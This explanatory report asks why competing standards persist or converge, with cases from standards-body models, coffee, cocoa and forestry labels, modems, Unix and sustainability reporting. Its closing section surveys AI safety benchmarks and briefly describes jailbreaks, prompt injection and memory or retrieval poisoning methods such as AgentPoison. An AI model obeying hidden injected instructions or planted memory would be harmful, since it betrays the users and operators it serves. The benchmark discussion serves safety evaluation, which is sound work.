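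Economists call this sort of search forum shopping. Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model a sponsor with a design to promote and a choice of bodies that could endorse it. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the simplest version. Users gain *a* + *b* + *c* from adopting the standard, where *a* is the part of its appeal that everyone can see, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is what the sponsor concedes to them, for instance by charging no royalties. The sponsor's profit falls as *c* rises. The body examines the design, learns *b*, and endorses the standard if

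*a* + *b* + *c* + *α* × (the sponsor's profit) ≥ 0.

The weight *α* measures how much the body cares about the sponsor's interests. If *α* is zero, the body cares only about users. Users never see *b*, but they know each body's *α*, and they adopt an endorsed standard only if they expect to gain on average.

In this example with made-up numbers, *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the sponsor's profit from an adopted standard is 10 − *c*²/2. The standard is weak, with *a* at −8. The table shows the sponsor's best concession for each of three bodies, and what it leads to.

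| Body's sympathy (*α*) | Concession (*c*) | Chance of endorsement | Sponsor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 51% | 2.6 |

The strictest body turns the sponsor down too often. The middle one endorses whenever *b* is at least 2. Hidden quality then averages 6 among the standards it endorses, just enough to offset −8 + 2, so users adopt. If the sponsor took the same offer to the friendliest body, it would get an endorsement for anything with *b* above −2. The average would be only 4, so users would expect to lose 2 and would ignore the endorsement. To get them to adopt, the sponsor would have to concede 3.1, and it would lose more from that concession than it gained from the extra approvals. The middle body is the best of all possible bodies for this sponsor.

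For a more attractive standard, with *a* at −1.5, the sponsor does best by choosing the friendliest of the three bodies and conceding only 1. That body endorses the standard 95% of the time, and the sponsor makes 9.0 on average. The model's main result is that sponsors of attractive standards go to friendlier bodies and concede less.

Users discount endorsements from lenient standards bodies, so sponsors don't all choose the most lenient one. Different sponsors prefer different bodies, which allows several to survive. Lerner and Tirole also find that when there are few bodies, a sponsor may have to concede more than it would like, which gives it a reason to welcome a new one.

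Chiao and colleagues tested these predictions on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies. As predicted, the bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions, even after allowing for differences between industries, and the link was stronger in fields with many bodies. These correlations across bodies' rules do not show any particular sponsor shopping around. Cargill describes one that did, Sun Microsystems, which took its programming language Java first to a joint committee of the international standards organisations and then to Ecma International. Sun withdrew both times, first over who would maintain the standard and then over intellectual property. Java was already widely used, and Sun had little need of a standards body's approval.

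In the model, users know how far to trust each standards body. Engineers choosing a chip interface may know nearly that much, but someone buying a shirt does not. When buyers cannot tell a strict code from a lenient one, a sponsor loses less credibility by backing a lenient one.

### More alike, and still separate

Organisations may also keep their standards apart even when they hardly disagree. *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen, 2012) is an in-depth case study of sustainability standards for coffee, where labels that began in social movements compete with labels that began in the industry. Fairtrade, which grew out of the alternative trade movement, offers small and poor producers a price premium. Organic labels came from groups worried about pesticides, and the Smithsonian's Bird Friendly label came from conservationists. Utz, which began with the Dutch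 retailer Ahold and some development charities, served large roasters and retailers. The Rainforest Alliance also worked with mainstream companies.

Reinecke and colleagues found that these organisations claimed to share the same overarching aims and that their standards were becoming increasingly similar, yet each kept promoting its own. They attribute this to two simultaneous processes. The organisations converged on the rules of the game, meaning what counts as a proper sustainability standard, but they differed in attributes, the features that distinguish one standard from another, such as Fairtrade's price premium. Agreement on the rules made the whole group of standards respectable, and the attributes gave each organisation a reason to continue with its own.

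If that is right, convergence in content does not necessarily bring standards closer to a merger, and may even push organisations to stress their remaining differences. A study of one industry can show that the two processes occurred together in coffee, but not how common this is.

Funding gives organisations a reason to be distinct. Most of the labels in ISEAL, an alliance of standard-setting organisations, depended on grants from governments and development agencies, according to *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance* (Fransen, 2015). The donors wanted each label to show its own results, but also wanted the labels to reduce the harm done by having so many.

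### The umbrellas multiply too

By the early 2010s, coffee and cocoa had several umbrella bodies to coordinate their rival standards. Fransen wanted to know why there was more than one, since most research had treated ISEAL as the only umbrella body that mattered. The study draws on 35 interviews with people from umbrella bodies, labels, companies, charities and governments, most held between May 2011 and July 2013. Fransen also read policy documents from 2002 to 2013 and observed four professional meetings.

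ISEAL grew out of discussions in 1999 between standards organisations, charities and academics. It publishes standards for how to write and run standards. It also brought Fairtrade, Utz and the Rainforest Alliance to a roundtable, where they agreed to stop criticising one another in public and to try training their auditors together. But ISEAL belonged to its members, who wanted to protect what made each of them different. One member told Fransen that ISEAL "does not rule who among us is the best". The members could not agree on shared inspections either, because Fairtrade would not give up its own auditing company.

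Coffee roasters wanted something faster than the existing labels, so in 2003 a German development agency brought them together with growers and charities to write a baseline code, the Common Code for the Coffee Community, or 4C. It was meant to be an easy first step for farmers before they moved up to a stricter label. Companies soon counted 4C coffee towards their sustainability targets. By 2009 Tchibo and Nestlé alone had verified more than 500,000 tons of it, while Utz had certified 306,000 tons worldwide and Fairtrade 165,000. The organisations behind the other labels worried that 4C had become a lenient competitor. 4C then joined ISEAL as an ordinary member, alongside the labels it was supposed to support.

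Big retailers, including Wal-Mart, Carrefour and Migros, backed the Global Social Compliance Programme, which began in 2006. It compared each label's requirements with a reference standard and gave the label a score. The programme's founders offered ISEAL a partnership in which all ISEAL members would go through the comparison. ISEAL declined because its members disliked being scored by outsiders. The two later agreed to take their basic data from the same source, but ISEAL kept developing its own comparison tool, without overall rankings. One label's representative complained about the work of repeatedly explaining the label to people making comparisons.

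The Dutch government, companies and charities founded the Sustainable Trade Initiative (IDH) in 2008, and the government gave it €105 million. Food brands in its coffee programme thought ISEAL's roundtable was too slow and planned another. An IDH representative said the idea was to put the labels in a room, "lock the door, and not let them out until they agree". IDH was also funding Utz, one of the labels it hoped to coordinate.

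The cocoa case most closely resembles the comic. In 2011 the Danish Standards Foundation proposed a European standard for sustainable cocoa, arguing that the number of schemes confused companies. The proposal acknowledged Utz and Fairtrade but said there was "not yet a European or international standard", and it promised to "unify requirements for the cocoa supply chain". Nobody Fransen interviewed would say on the record who had asked for it, but they all assumed it was the chocolate brands. ISEAL lobbied against the plan, arguing that the new standard would be weaker than the existing labels and would confuse consumers further. The European standards body CEN went ahead in 2012. ISEAL, Utz and the Rainforest Alliance then joined the drafting, because CEN's official standing meant the standard would probably matter even without them.

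Fransen argues that there were several umbrellas because each had a different coalition behind it, and each coalition saw a different problem. The brands feared running short of coffee and cocoa, and wanted more farmers certified quickly and cheaply. Retailers feared embarrassment in front of their customers and wanted to know which labels they could rely on. The labelling organisations wanted credibility and funding, and a new field meant new work for professional standards writers. A single umbrella would have had to favour one of these aims over the others. Fransen also considered whether the umbrella bodies were dividing the labour, but found that they mostly worked at the same scale with similar tools.

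This is the closest documented instance of the comic's claim, but none of the umbrellas meets all three of its conditions. The cocoa standard's sponsors wanted to unify the field, but CEN had not finished the standard when Fransen wrote, so nobody could have adopted it. Companies adopted 4C while the older labels stayed in use, but its founders had not meant it to replace them. The evidence is stronger for a looser claim, that people trying to reduce the confusion kept creating more bodies. Coffee and cocoa were also extreme cases, as Fransen acknowledges. Most farm commodities had three of these umbrellas (ISEAL, IDH and the retailers' programme), while coffee and cocoa each had a fourth. A study that reconstructs decisions from interviews also cannot fully rule out other explanations.

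### The case for a rival committee

*The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (van Wegberg, 2003) argues that critics of fragmentation overlook how a single group that includes everybody can also fail. If an industry-wide committee tightens its rules to stop the sponsors of rival designs from holding out, those sponsors lose influence and may leave to found their own group. A committee can also speed up by excluding awkward members, but they may then form their own group too. Slow committees are therefore another source of new standards, and van Wegberg argues that the resulting competition can also cure the slowness.

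Van Wegberg's model has four firms. Two sponsor rival designs, and the other two are neutral and only want there to be a standard. The four firms either negotiate in one committee or split into two committees, each with one sponsor and one neutral firm. If one of the two committees settles first, the other adopts its standard. If all four firms end up on one standard, each receives *c*, and the winning sponsor receives an extra *a*. If two standards come out at once, each sponsor receives *a* and the neutral firms get nothing.

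Suppose *a* and *c* are both 1, and a payoff loses half its value with each round of delay. In the single committee, each sponsor sometimes insists and sometimes gives way, and they agree in 39% of rounds. With two committees, at least one settles in 85% of rounds. But the two-committee process ends with a single standard only 55% of the time, and otherwise with two.

| | One committee | Two rival committees |
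|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decision in each round | 39% | 85% |
| Chance that it ends in one standard | 100% | 55% |
| Average payoff to each sponsor | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Average payoff to each neutral firm | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The total payoff is nearly the same, at 2.82 with one committee and 2.86 with two. But with two committees, sponsors do better and neutral firms do worse, so the firms with the most to gain from writing a standard also want a separate committee. With *c* still at 1, sponsors prefer the single committee only if *a* is below about 0.63. Van Wegberg also finds a few cases in which the single committee is faster. This happens when sponsors gain almost nothing extra from winning and delay does little harm, because rival committees then wait to avoid choosing different standards at the same moment.

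A rival group can run into the same trouble it was meant to avoid. Cargill recalls 88open, a consortium that Motorola formed to promote its 88000 chip. When Sun announced a competing consortium, 88open launched early, before its partners had agreed on its purpose, and they disagreed on stage at the opening press conference. Cargill thinks this is common in groups formed to oppose another standard, because their members often oppose different things.

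Van Wegberg's result also depends on the slower committee giving up its own design as soon as the other one settles. That assumption is reasonable for compatibility standards with strong network effects. But the owner of a labour code or a coffee label can keep its members and donors for years without winning, and would risk losing them by adopting a rival's standard. During the JO-IN talks on clothing codes, an outside competitor, BSCI, was recruiting retailers. According to Fransen's thesis, this pressure did not help the talks, although outside competition is supposed to encourage agreement. BSCI made its deal with SAI, one of the organisations taking part.

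## When do competing standards merge or give way to one?

Clothing brands were still choosing among rival labour codes more than a decade after the first ones appeared. Electronics and chemical companies came under public pressure too, but each of those industries ended up with a single organisation. Luc Fransen and Thomas Conzelmann's *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* compares these three industries and forestry, where two organisations compete, to find out why the outcomes differed.

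### Four industries compared

Fransen and Conzelmann took eight possible explanations from earlier research, four about the industry itself and four about the first organisation to set rules for it. The table shows what each explanation predicts and whether its condition held in each industry.

| Condition | Predicts | Forestry (several) | Clothing (several) | Electronics (one) | Chemicals (one) |
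|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large firms dominate | One | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms are equally exposed to criticism | One | No | No | No | Yes |
| Firms make and sell similar things | One | No | No | No | No |
| Compliance could reveal trade secrets | Several | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Campaigners or unions help run the first standard | Several | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The first standard is strict | Several | Yes | In part | No | No |
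| The first standard starts at national level | Several | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Business associations back the first standard | One | No | No | No | Yes |

Only three conditions match the outcome in all four industries: how far large firms dominate, whether campaigners have a say, and how strict the first standard is. The similarity of firms could not explain why outcomes differed, because firms varied widely in all four industries.

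Forestry shows how a strict first standard can produce a rival. The World Wide Fund for Nature and other environmental groups, with a few businesses, created the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 after governments had failed to agree on a treaty. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, so companies have only a third of the voting power. Many forest owners thought the rules were impractical and costly, and supported national schemes of their own. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) then gave those schemes international recognition. Fransen and Conzelmann cite a study that found that companies were much less likely to seek FSC certification if they knew of an industry-run alternative.

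In electronics, large companies such as HP, Dell and IBM led the writing of a common code in 2004. No big campaign group yet focused mainly on conditions in electronics factories, so the companies did not have to decide whether to give one a vote. The code did not mention International Labour Organization conventions or a living wage. Companies that wanted to do more could do so separately, as HP did by holding its own talks with critics.

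The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada and the United States and spread after disasters at Seveso in Italy in 1976 and Bhopal in India in 1984. An accident at one chemical plant harms the whole industry's reputation, so even obscure firms had a reason to take part. Many national trade associations also made the programme a condition of membership. By 2010, 54 associations covering 60 economies had signed up.

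These cases cannot show which of the three causes matters most. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and the four industries cover only two, if clothing's mixed standards count as strict. None has a few dominant firms and a strict first standard, or many small firms and a lenient one. The causes also affect each other, because a few large companies can more easily keep campaigners out, and campaigners who get in usually ask for stricter rules. Fransen and Conzelmann describe their work as a check on whether the explanations are plausible, and say it can't measure their relative strength.

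An industry that unites behind one programme may also end up with weak rules. When the electronics coalition later offered campaigners an advisory role, they refused because it gave them too little influence. In the chemical industry, companies in different countries report on different substances, and studies have found that associations often fail to oversee how members carry out the programme. Fransen and Conzelmann list such differences in how one programme is applied as a separate kind of fragmentation, but they leave it out of their comparison. The chemical industry would look less united if they included it.

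A single standard may not last, either. In 2012 Apple announced that the Fair Labor Association, one of the clothing organisations, would audit its supplier Foxconn, and HP endorsed another, Social Accountability International. Both companies stayed in the electronics coalition, but Fransen and Conzelmann thought the industry would probably fragment if other companies did the same.

### Forestry, coffee and textiles

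*Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation* (Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond, 2013) reports more than 20 standards in textiles and seven or eight in coffee, but a near-duopoly in forestry. Industry groups in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Finland and elsewhere had responded to the FSC by creating national schemes. The PEFC started in 1999 as a European body and became an umbrella for these schemes. It recognised schemes in Australia and Chile in 2004, and by 2012 it had recognised schemes in 30 countries.

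The two studies agree about what happened but use different comparisons. Fransen and Conzelmann compare forestry with industries that have one standard, so two standards look like fragmentation. Turcotte and colleagues compare it with its own earlier state and with textiles. The national schemes continued under the PEFC, so forest owners in Canada and Chile still followed different rules, although timber buyers had fewer labels to understand.

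Competition improved the weaker standards here, but with help from campaigners who compared the schemes in public and buyers who cared about the result. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot responded to a claim that the American industry's scheme was as good as the FSC's by ordering an independent study. The study found the FSC superior, and the industry then substantially revised its scheme. Swedish and Finnish studies put similar pressure on the PEFC.

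This history also raises a problem for the explanation based on first standards. American timber companies had launched the Tree Farm System in 1941 to fight forest fires and avoid government regulation. If that counts as forestry's first standard, the industry began with a lenient, business-run standard and fragmented anyway. Fransen and Conzelmann start with the FSC, which is reasonable because they study global standards and the Tree Farm System was American. But clothing poses a similar problem. Its first four joint organisations appeared at about the same time, so the field was divided before any firm could react to a strict first standard by founding a rival.

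Coffee standards organizations cooperated more but also became more divided. Before 4C could become a full member of ISEAL, it had to justify the need for another coffee standard, and it committed to working with the stricter labels. In the same period, Fair Trade USA left Fairtrade International because it wanted to certify plantations as well as cooperatives, and launched its own standard.

Turcotte and colleagues compare these events with three theories. If firms create standards to solve market problems, the cost of duplication should push firms towards fewer standards. If standards express ideals, their number should fall as people come to share the same norms. If standards are settlements between groups with conflicting interests, they should last as long as the conflict does. They argue that each theory explains some episodes. Fair Trade USA's departure fits the third theory best,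 since the two sides disagreed about which farmers the label was for.

### The 56K modem war

Modem users had much more to gain from a common standard than coffee buyers did. In the mid-1990s, many American households reached the internet through a modem, which sent data over a telephone line at up to 33 kilobits per second (33K). Rockwell's chips dominated the market, and US Robotics was its largest reseller. US Robotics developed a standard called X2 for the next generation of modems, which had a top speed of 56K. Rockwell was afraid of missing the move to 56K, so it joined Motorola and Lucent to develop a rival standard, K56Flex. Modems using each standard went on sale in early 1997.

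Within six months the two modem standards were about equal in price and quality. But a customer whose modem used one standard and whose internet provider used the other could connect at 33K at best. By October 1997 just over half of providers had upgraded to one or the other, but none of the largest, such as AOL and AT&T, had. Simcoe and Watson cite evidence that small providers made the split worse. Where they competed for the same local customers, about half chose each standard, because differing from their neighbours protected them from competition.

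Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, models how this can hold up a whole market. Three providers and many consumers choose one of two equally good standards, or wait. Each standard has a few enthusiasts who adopt at once, and the remaining consumers do not mind which one wins. A provider's profit in each period is

*m* / (*n* + 1)²

where *m* is the demand from consumers on its standard and *n* is the number of providers sharing them. In Rysman's main example, *m* is 0.5 for one group of enthusiasts and 1 for all the other consumers together.

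| Provider's position | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Alone, with enthusiasts only | 0.125 |
| Sharing with one other, enthusiasts only | 0.056 |
| Sharing with one other, after the other consumers join | 0.167 |

In the model, while most consumers are waiting, a provider earns more by choosing the standard its competitor has not chosen. Once most consumers have joined a standard, a provider would rather share it with the competitor than be alone on the other. If providers care more about avoiding competition, they choose different standards. Consumers then can't infer much from a small lead about which standard will win, so they wait longer, which gives providers more reason to split. Another possible outcome is that everyone follows the first small lead and the market settles quickly. If there is only one standard, consumers adopt it immediately.

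The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had begun work on a common standard for 56K modems in March 1997, and one of its working groups proposed a design that December. In January 1998, Lucent and 3Com, which had taken over US Robotics, agreed to adopt it. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Lucent and 3Com end 56K modem feud* (1998), a Lucent spokesman admitted that neither company had wanted to give up its own technology, but said that doing so made sense now that they knew what the common standard would look like.

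The ITU agreed on the specification, V.90, on 6 February. It reached that stage faster than any previous ITU modem standard, according to ITU's *Agreement reached on 56K Modem standard* (1998). V.90 combined parts of both designs and did not work directly with either, but owners of the older modems could generally convert them with a software upgrade. ITU's *56K Modem Standard Continues to Break New Ground* (1998) reported that by late October manufacturers had supplied more than 20 million V.90 modems and had largely stopped using the old designs.

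US Robotics seems to have had the most to lose, since X2 was slightly ahead in the market. One explanation Simcoe and Watson report is that it was willing to compromise because it had never expected X2 to win outright. Its lead helped it in the negotiations, where Rockwell and the others agreed to include much of its patented technology in V.90. US Robotics would no longer have to license and resell Rockwell's designs, as it had with 33K modems.

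For a few months, V.90 was a third standard alongside the two it was meant to replace, as in the comic. Then people adopted it, and the other two went out of use. Demand for internet access was already growing, so V.90 doesn't explain all the modem sales in 1998, but the largest providers had held back until it arrived.

Strong network effects do not always settle things so quickly. In the 1980s, dozens of computer makers sold their own versions of the Unix operating system, and many liked being different for the same reason the small internet providers did. In 1987 AT&T, which had created Unix, and Sun Microsystems announced that they would develop one version together. Competitors who feared being shut out founded the Open Software Foundation the next year, and AT&T, Sun and their allies responded with a consortium called Unix International. The two camps began working together only in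 1993, when Windows and the free system Linux threatened them both. Their consortia eventually became The Open Group, which owns the Unix trademark and certifies products against a single specification. By then much of the market they had fought over was moving to Windows.

### UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance

Two of the competing coffee labels, UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance, eventually became one. They announced the merger and plans for a single farming standard on 7 June 2017, according to SG Network's *The Rainforest Alliance and UTZ to merge* (2017). UTZ's director, Han de Groot, said in Sustainable Brands' *Rainforest Alliance, UTZ Merge to Create Single Agriculture Sustainability Standard* that many farms held two or even three certificates, which added costs but few benefits. About 182,000 cocoa, coffee and tea farmers were certified under both standards and would in future need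 only one audit, according to organic-market.info's *Rainforest Alliance and UTZ merge*.

UTZ gave up its name because the partners hoped to keep the Rainforest Alliance's recognition among consumers. But de Groot became chief executive of the merged organisation, and the Rainforest Alliance's president took a lower post as head of programmes and advocacy.

Rainforest Alliance and UTZ completed their legal merger in January 2018, but combining their standards took much longer. They planned to publish a common standard in early 2019, according to the Coffee Habitat blog post *Rainforest Alliance and UTZ to merge*, but it came out in 2020. Meanwhile, the two certification programmes ran side by side. A new seal meant to replace both old ones appeared on products from September 2020, as Rainforest Alliance (2020) announced. Under the Rainforest Alliance's timetable, companies could submit packaging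 designs with the old labels until the end of 2022. Farms began moving to the new standard in July 2021 and had until 1 July 2023 to finish, according to Rainforest Alliance (2024).

That was six years after the announcement, even though both organisations wanted to merge. A single management controlled both programmes and could close them, whereas each of the clothing organisations in the JO-IN project had kept its own code to go back to.

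The benefit to farms and forests is less clear. Coffee Habitat complained that UTZ's environmental rules were vague and that the Rainforest Alliance had just removed most of its formerly decent requirements for growing coffee in shade. Janina Grabs, who collected data on more than 1,900 farms in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica, writes in Evidensia's *How effective is private regulation in incentivizing more sustainable production practices* that most labels softened or postponed their costliest demands to reach more farmers. Certified farms did better than others on practices that raised yields or paid off in the long run, but mostly no better on the costliest ones, such as organic farming and higher wages. Buyers also kept their costs down by playing labels off against each other. The merger gave them one fewer label to use this way, but Fairtrade, 4C, the organic labels and several companies'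 own schemes remained.

On 8 September 2025, the merged organisation announced another standard, with a separate seal, for regenerative agriculture, which aims to restore soil and ecosystems (Rainforest Alliance, 2025). It does not replace the main standard, according to Rainforest Alliance's *Launching 2025 Regenerative Agriculture Standard* (2025). Rainforest Alliance's *Getting Started with the Regenerative Agriculture Standard* describes it as an add-on, open to certified coffee farms from 1 March 2026, and farms new to certification must adopt both, so the two standards don't compete. But only days before the announcement, another organisation, the Global Coffee Platform, had proposed a "common language" for regenerative coffee farming, as Daily Coffee News' *Rainforest Alliance Launching Regenerative Agriculture Certification for Coffee* (2025) noted. The platform's guidance repeatedly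 cited the Rainforest Alliance's earlier work on the subject.

### Company sustainability reporting

Rules for how companies report on matters such as climate and working conditions have only partly converged. By 2020 companies could choose from several sets. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), founded in 1997, covered a company's effects on people and the environment. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), the International Integrated Reporting Council and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board wrote mainly for investors, who wanted to know how these matters might affect the company's finances. A task force created by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, added climate recommendations in 2017.

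SASB and the reporting council merged in 2021 to form the Value Reporting Foundation. That November, the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards required in more than 140 jurisdictions, announced a new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation in 2022. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, incorporating the climate task force's recommendations, and the task force disbanded that October. The ISSB now maintains SASB's industry standards, and its own general standard directs companies to consider them.

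The organisations that gave way wrote for much the same readers, and none could make companies use its rules. The IFRS Foundation couldn't either, but it already worked with the regulators who could. Joining it gave the smaller organisations' work a better chance of becoming law.

GRI had less reason to join. Its standards also serve workers, local communities and other people a company affects, who may care about harm that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. In 2022 it agreed to coordinate its work with the IFRS Foundation but remained independent.

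The European Union adopted its own standards in 2023. They cover both a company's effects on the world and the world's effects on its finances, so they overlap with GRI's standards and with the ISSB's. The EU could require companies to use them without waiting for the other bodies to agree. In 2024 its technical advisers and the ISSB published guidance, in effect a crosswalk, to help companies satisfy both sets of rules. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit compulsory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Fewer companies would have to follow the European rules, but the rules would remain separate from the other bodies' standards. At the start of 2026, fewer bodies were writing standards for investors, but large international companies could still face three sets of standards.

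### Conditions for convergence

The cases suggest four conditions that help standards converge, but there are too few cases to show that any one condition is necessary. The Unix makers' long quarrel suggests that strong network effects alone are not enough.

- Users lose a lot from a mismatch. The wrong modem cost its owner about two-fifths of the promised speed. A shopper loses nothing comparable when two shirts come from factories with different labour codes.
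- A powerful buyer or regulator insists on one standard. Chemical associations did this when they made Responsible Care compulsory for members. The British government, by contrast, accepted timber certified by either the FSC or the PEFC, so its suppliers had no need to choose between them.
- The rival organisations merge, and the new management closes the old programmes. UTZ's label disappeared because the people in charge of it had agreed to replace it.
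- The result has a shared owner that the rivals can accept. The ITU and the IFRS Foundation could each take over work from competing groups without handing victory to one of them. A shared owner may keep the benefits from users, however. Simcoe and Watson cite an estimate that, in a competitive market, the American railways' change of gauge in 1886 would have cut freight prices by 27% on the routes studied. Under the cartel that organised the change, prices hardly moved.

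## Do new AI safety benchmarks replace the old ones?

New AI safety benchmarks mostly don't replace the old ones. Researchers have published more than 200, and some older ones are still regularly used alongside newer tests of the same thing. But the pattern in the comic, where a new standard is meant to replace all the others, fits only loosely, because most new benchmarks cover a particular risk and few are meant to replace the rest. The big AI companies, whose choices would most influence which tests survive, publish results on hardly any public safety benchmarks, old or new.

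### How many benchmarks there are

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers only tests of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code, and counts 40.

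In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to find every benchmark in a narrower field. They ended up with 31, covering jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions an attacker inserts into what a model reads) and hallucination (falsehoods a model states as fact).

| Catalogue | Benchmarks | What it covers | Main weakness as a count |
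|---|---|---|---|
| Solanke | 195 | AI safety of every kind, 2018–2026 | Gives rules for recording a benchmark but no search procedure |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 | Any benchmark meant to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy | A sample |
| Miles Li and colleagues | 40 | Safety of agents, April 2023 to March 2026 | Includes papers that mainly present an attack |
| Chu and colleagues | 31 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, November 2022 to November 2024 | Ends in 2024 |

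The catalogues overlap to an unknown extent, so their totals can't be added together. The figure of 210 is also just the point at which Yu and colleagues stopped. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy", and studied the results in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

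The agent catalogue includes methods for planting false material in an agent's memory or in the documents it searches, such as AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG. Some of these are not strictly benchmarks.

Solanke puts only seven of the 195 benchmarks in a category called "Popular". This is the top level of a scale of complexity, and a benchmark qualifies if it is clearly a community standard or has many citations. The category is therefore better evidence of a benchmark's reputation than of how often people run it. Solanke developed the scale on an earlier set of 176 benchmarks and hasn't yet rerun the full analysis on all 195.

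The catalogues seem to conflict on whether new benchmarks are being released more slowly. Solanke found that releases peaked at 57 in 2023, up 307% from 2022, which implies about 14 that year. They then fell by 18% in 2024, to about 47, and more steeply in 2025. Solanke takes this as a sign that the field is starting to shift from expansion to consolidation. Miles Li and colleagues found that the number of agent-safety benchmarks grew from 2 in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025.

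Both can be right, because the first figure counts each year's releases and the second is a running total, which would keep rising even if releases halved every year. That doesn't explain why agent benchmarks grew fastest in 2025, while the releases Solanke counted were falling. The most likely reason is that researchers moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Researchers added only 38 agent benchmarks in a little over two years, compared with 57 benchmarks of all kinds in 2023 alone, so agent releases could easily speed up while total releases fell.

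Some of the fall may also be an artefact. A catalogue from early 2026 is more likely to miss a benchmark from autumn 2025 than one from 2023, because newer benchmarks have had less time to attract citations. The peak also depends on the subject. Of the 30 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues could date, 11 came out in 2023 and 19 in the first ten months of 2024.

Even if releases are falling, the total number of benchmarks is still growing. The number in use would shrink only if people stopped using old benchmarks faster than they took up new ones.

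### Whether people still use the old ones

AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests from 2023, is an obvious candidate for an old benchmark that is still in use. Solanke counts more than 2,600 citations of it. But the AdvBench paper also introduced a well-known method of jailbreaking models, so many researchers will have cited it for the method, and others will have mentioned the benchmark without running it. Chu and colleagues point out that there is no central record of which benchmarks people use, so studies of adoption have to rely on citations and on the stars that users give to code they like on GitHub, a software-sharing site.

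The benchmarks researchers choose for new work are better evidence. In 2026, Miles Li and colleagues compared twelve current models on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, dated from 2024, although newer tests of the same risk were available. They also describe SafeAgents, a 2025 study of how groups of agents fail, which ran its experiments on four existing benchmarks. These older benchmarks have so far survived by the test of whether first-time users still choose the old standard.

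General AI benchmarks can last much longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 tests of language models, the oldest of which had been out for nine and a half years. The study included only tests with reasonably current leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score, so it shows that an old benchmark can stay in use but not how many do.

Old benchmarks also have to work. Chu and colleagues had two doctoral researchers separately try to run the code for each of their 31, with a limit of four hours for setting it up and fixing it. Taking the better of the two attempts, the percentages they report work out as follows:

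| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No public code to run | 7 |

Getting a working benchmark to run took about two hours on average. The usual faults were mismatched software library versions and references to missing folders. Someone willing to repair the code could therefore use most of it. But two teams that repair the same benchmark differently may run slightly different tests under the same name.

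Solanke lists 137 of the 195 code repositories as "stale", along with 96 datasets, but doesn't define the word. A stale repository may still be in use, since a fixed set of questions needs little upkeep and changing the questions would spoil comparisons with earlier results. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between how often benchmark authors updated their code and how often other researchers cited the benchmark. They also found that benchmark authors updated their code more than researchers who wrote other papers on the same subjects.

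An unused benchmark may have been superseded, meaning that its users moved to a particular successor, or abandoned, meaning that nothing took its place. The three that would not run may have been abandoned, though someone may still be using their questions. Clear cases of one benchmark superseding another are easier to find outside safety. For example, AI developers report scores on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest whose organisers set new questions every year. Each edition has its year in its name and an obvious successor.

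Many safety benchmarks coexist. Miles Li and colleagues list five that focus on prompt injection against agents, all from 2024 or 2025. Agent Security Bench tests 16 kinds of attack against 11 defences. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent still does its job. WASP tests agents that browse the web, and MCP-SafetyBench tests a particular protocol for connecting agents to tools. All five compete if their purpose is to find out whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, but they complement one another if it is to find out how a certain kind of agent fails in a certain setting. A company that builds a web-browsing agent would have good reason to run WASP but little reason to treat it as a replacement for the others.

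### What AI companies report

A public benchmark would have a stronger claim to be the standard if the developers of leading models reported scores on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which results the developers of seven well-known models had published. It covered nine benchmarks of general capability, such as SWE-bench Verified for programming, and nine of safety and responsible use. The second group included BBQ, a 2021 test of social bias, and HarmBench, a test of whether models carry out harmful requests.

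The capability and safety groups each had nine benchmarks, so 63 results were possible in each group for the seven models. Developers had published 36 of the capability results and 5 of the safety results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had one on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

Companies do run internal safety evaluations and red-teaming, as Stanford HAI notes, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The list also covers only nine safety benchmarks out of some 200, so it would miss results that a company reported on a different one. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

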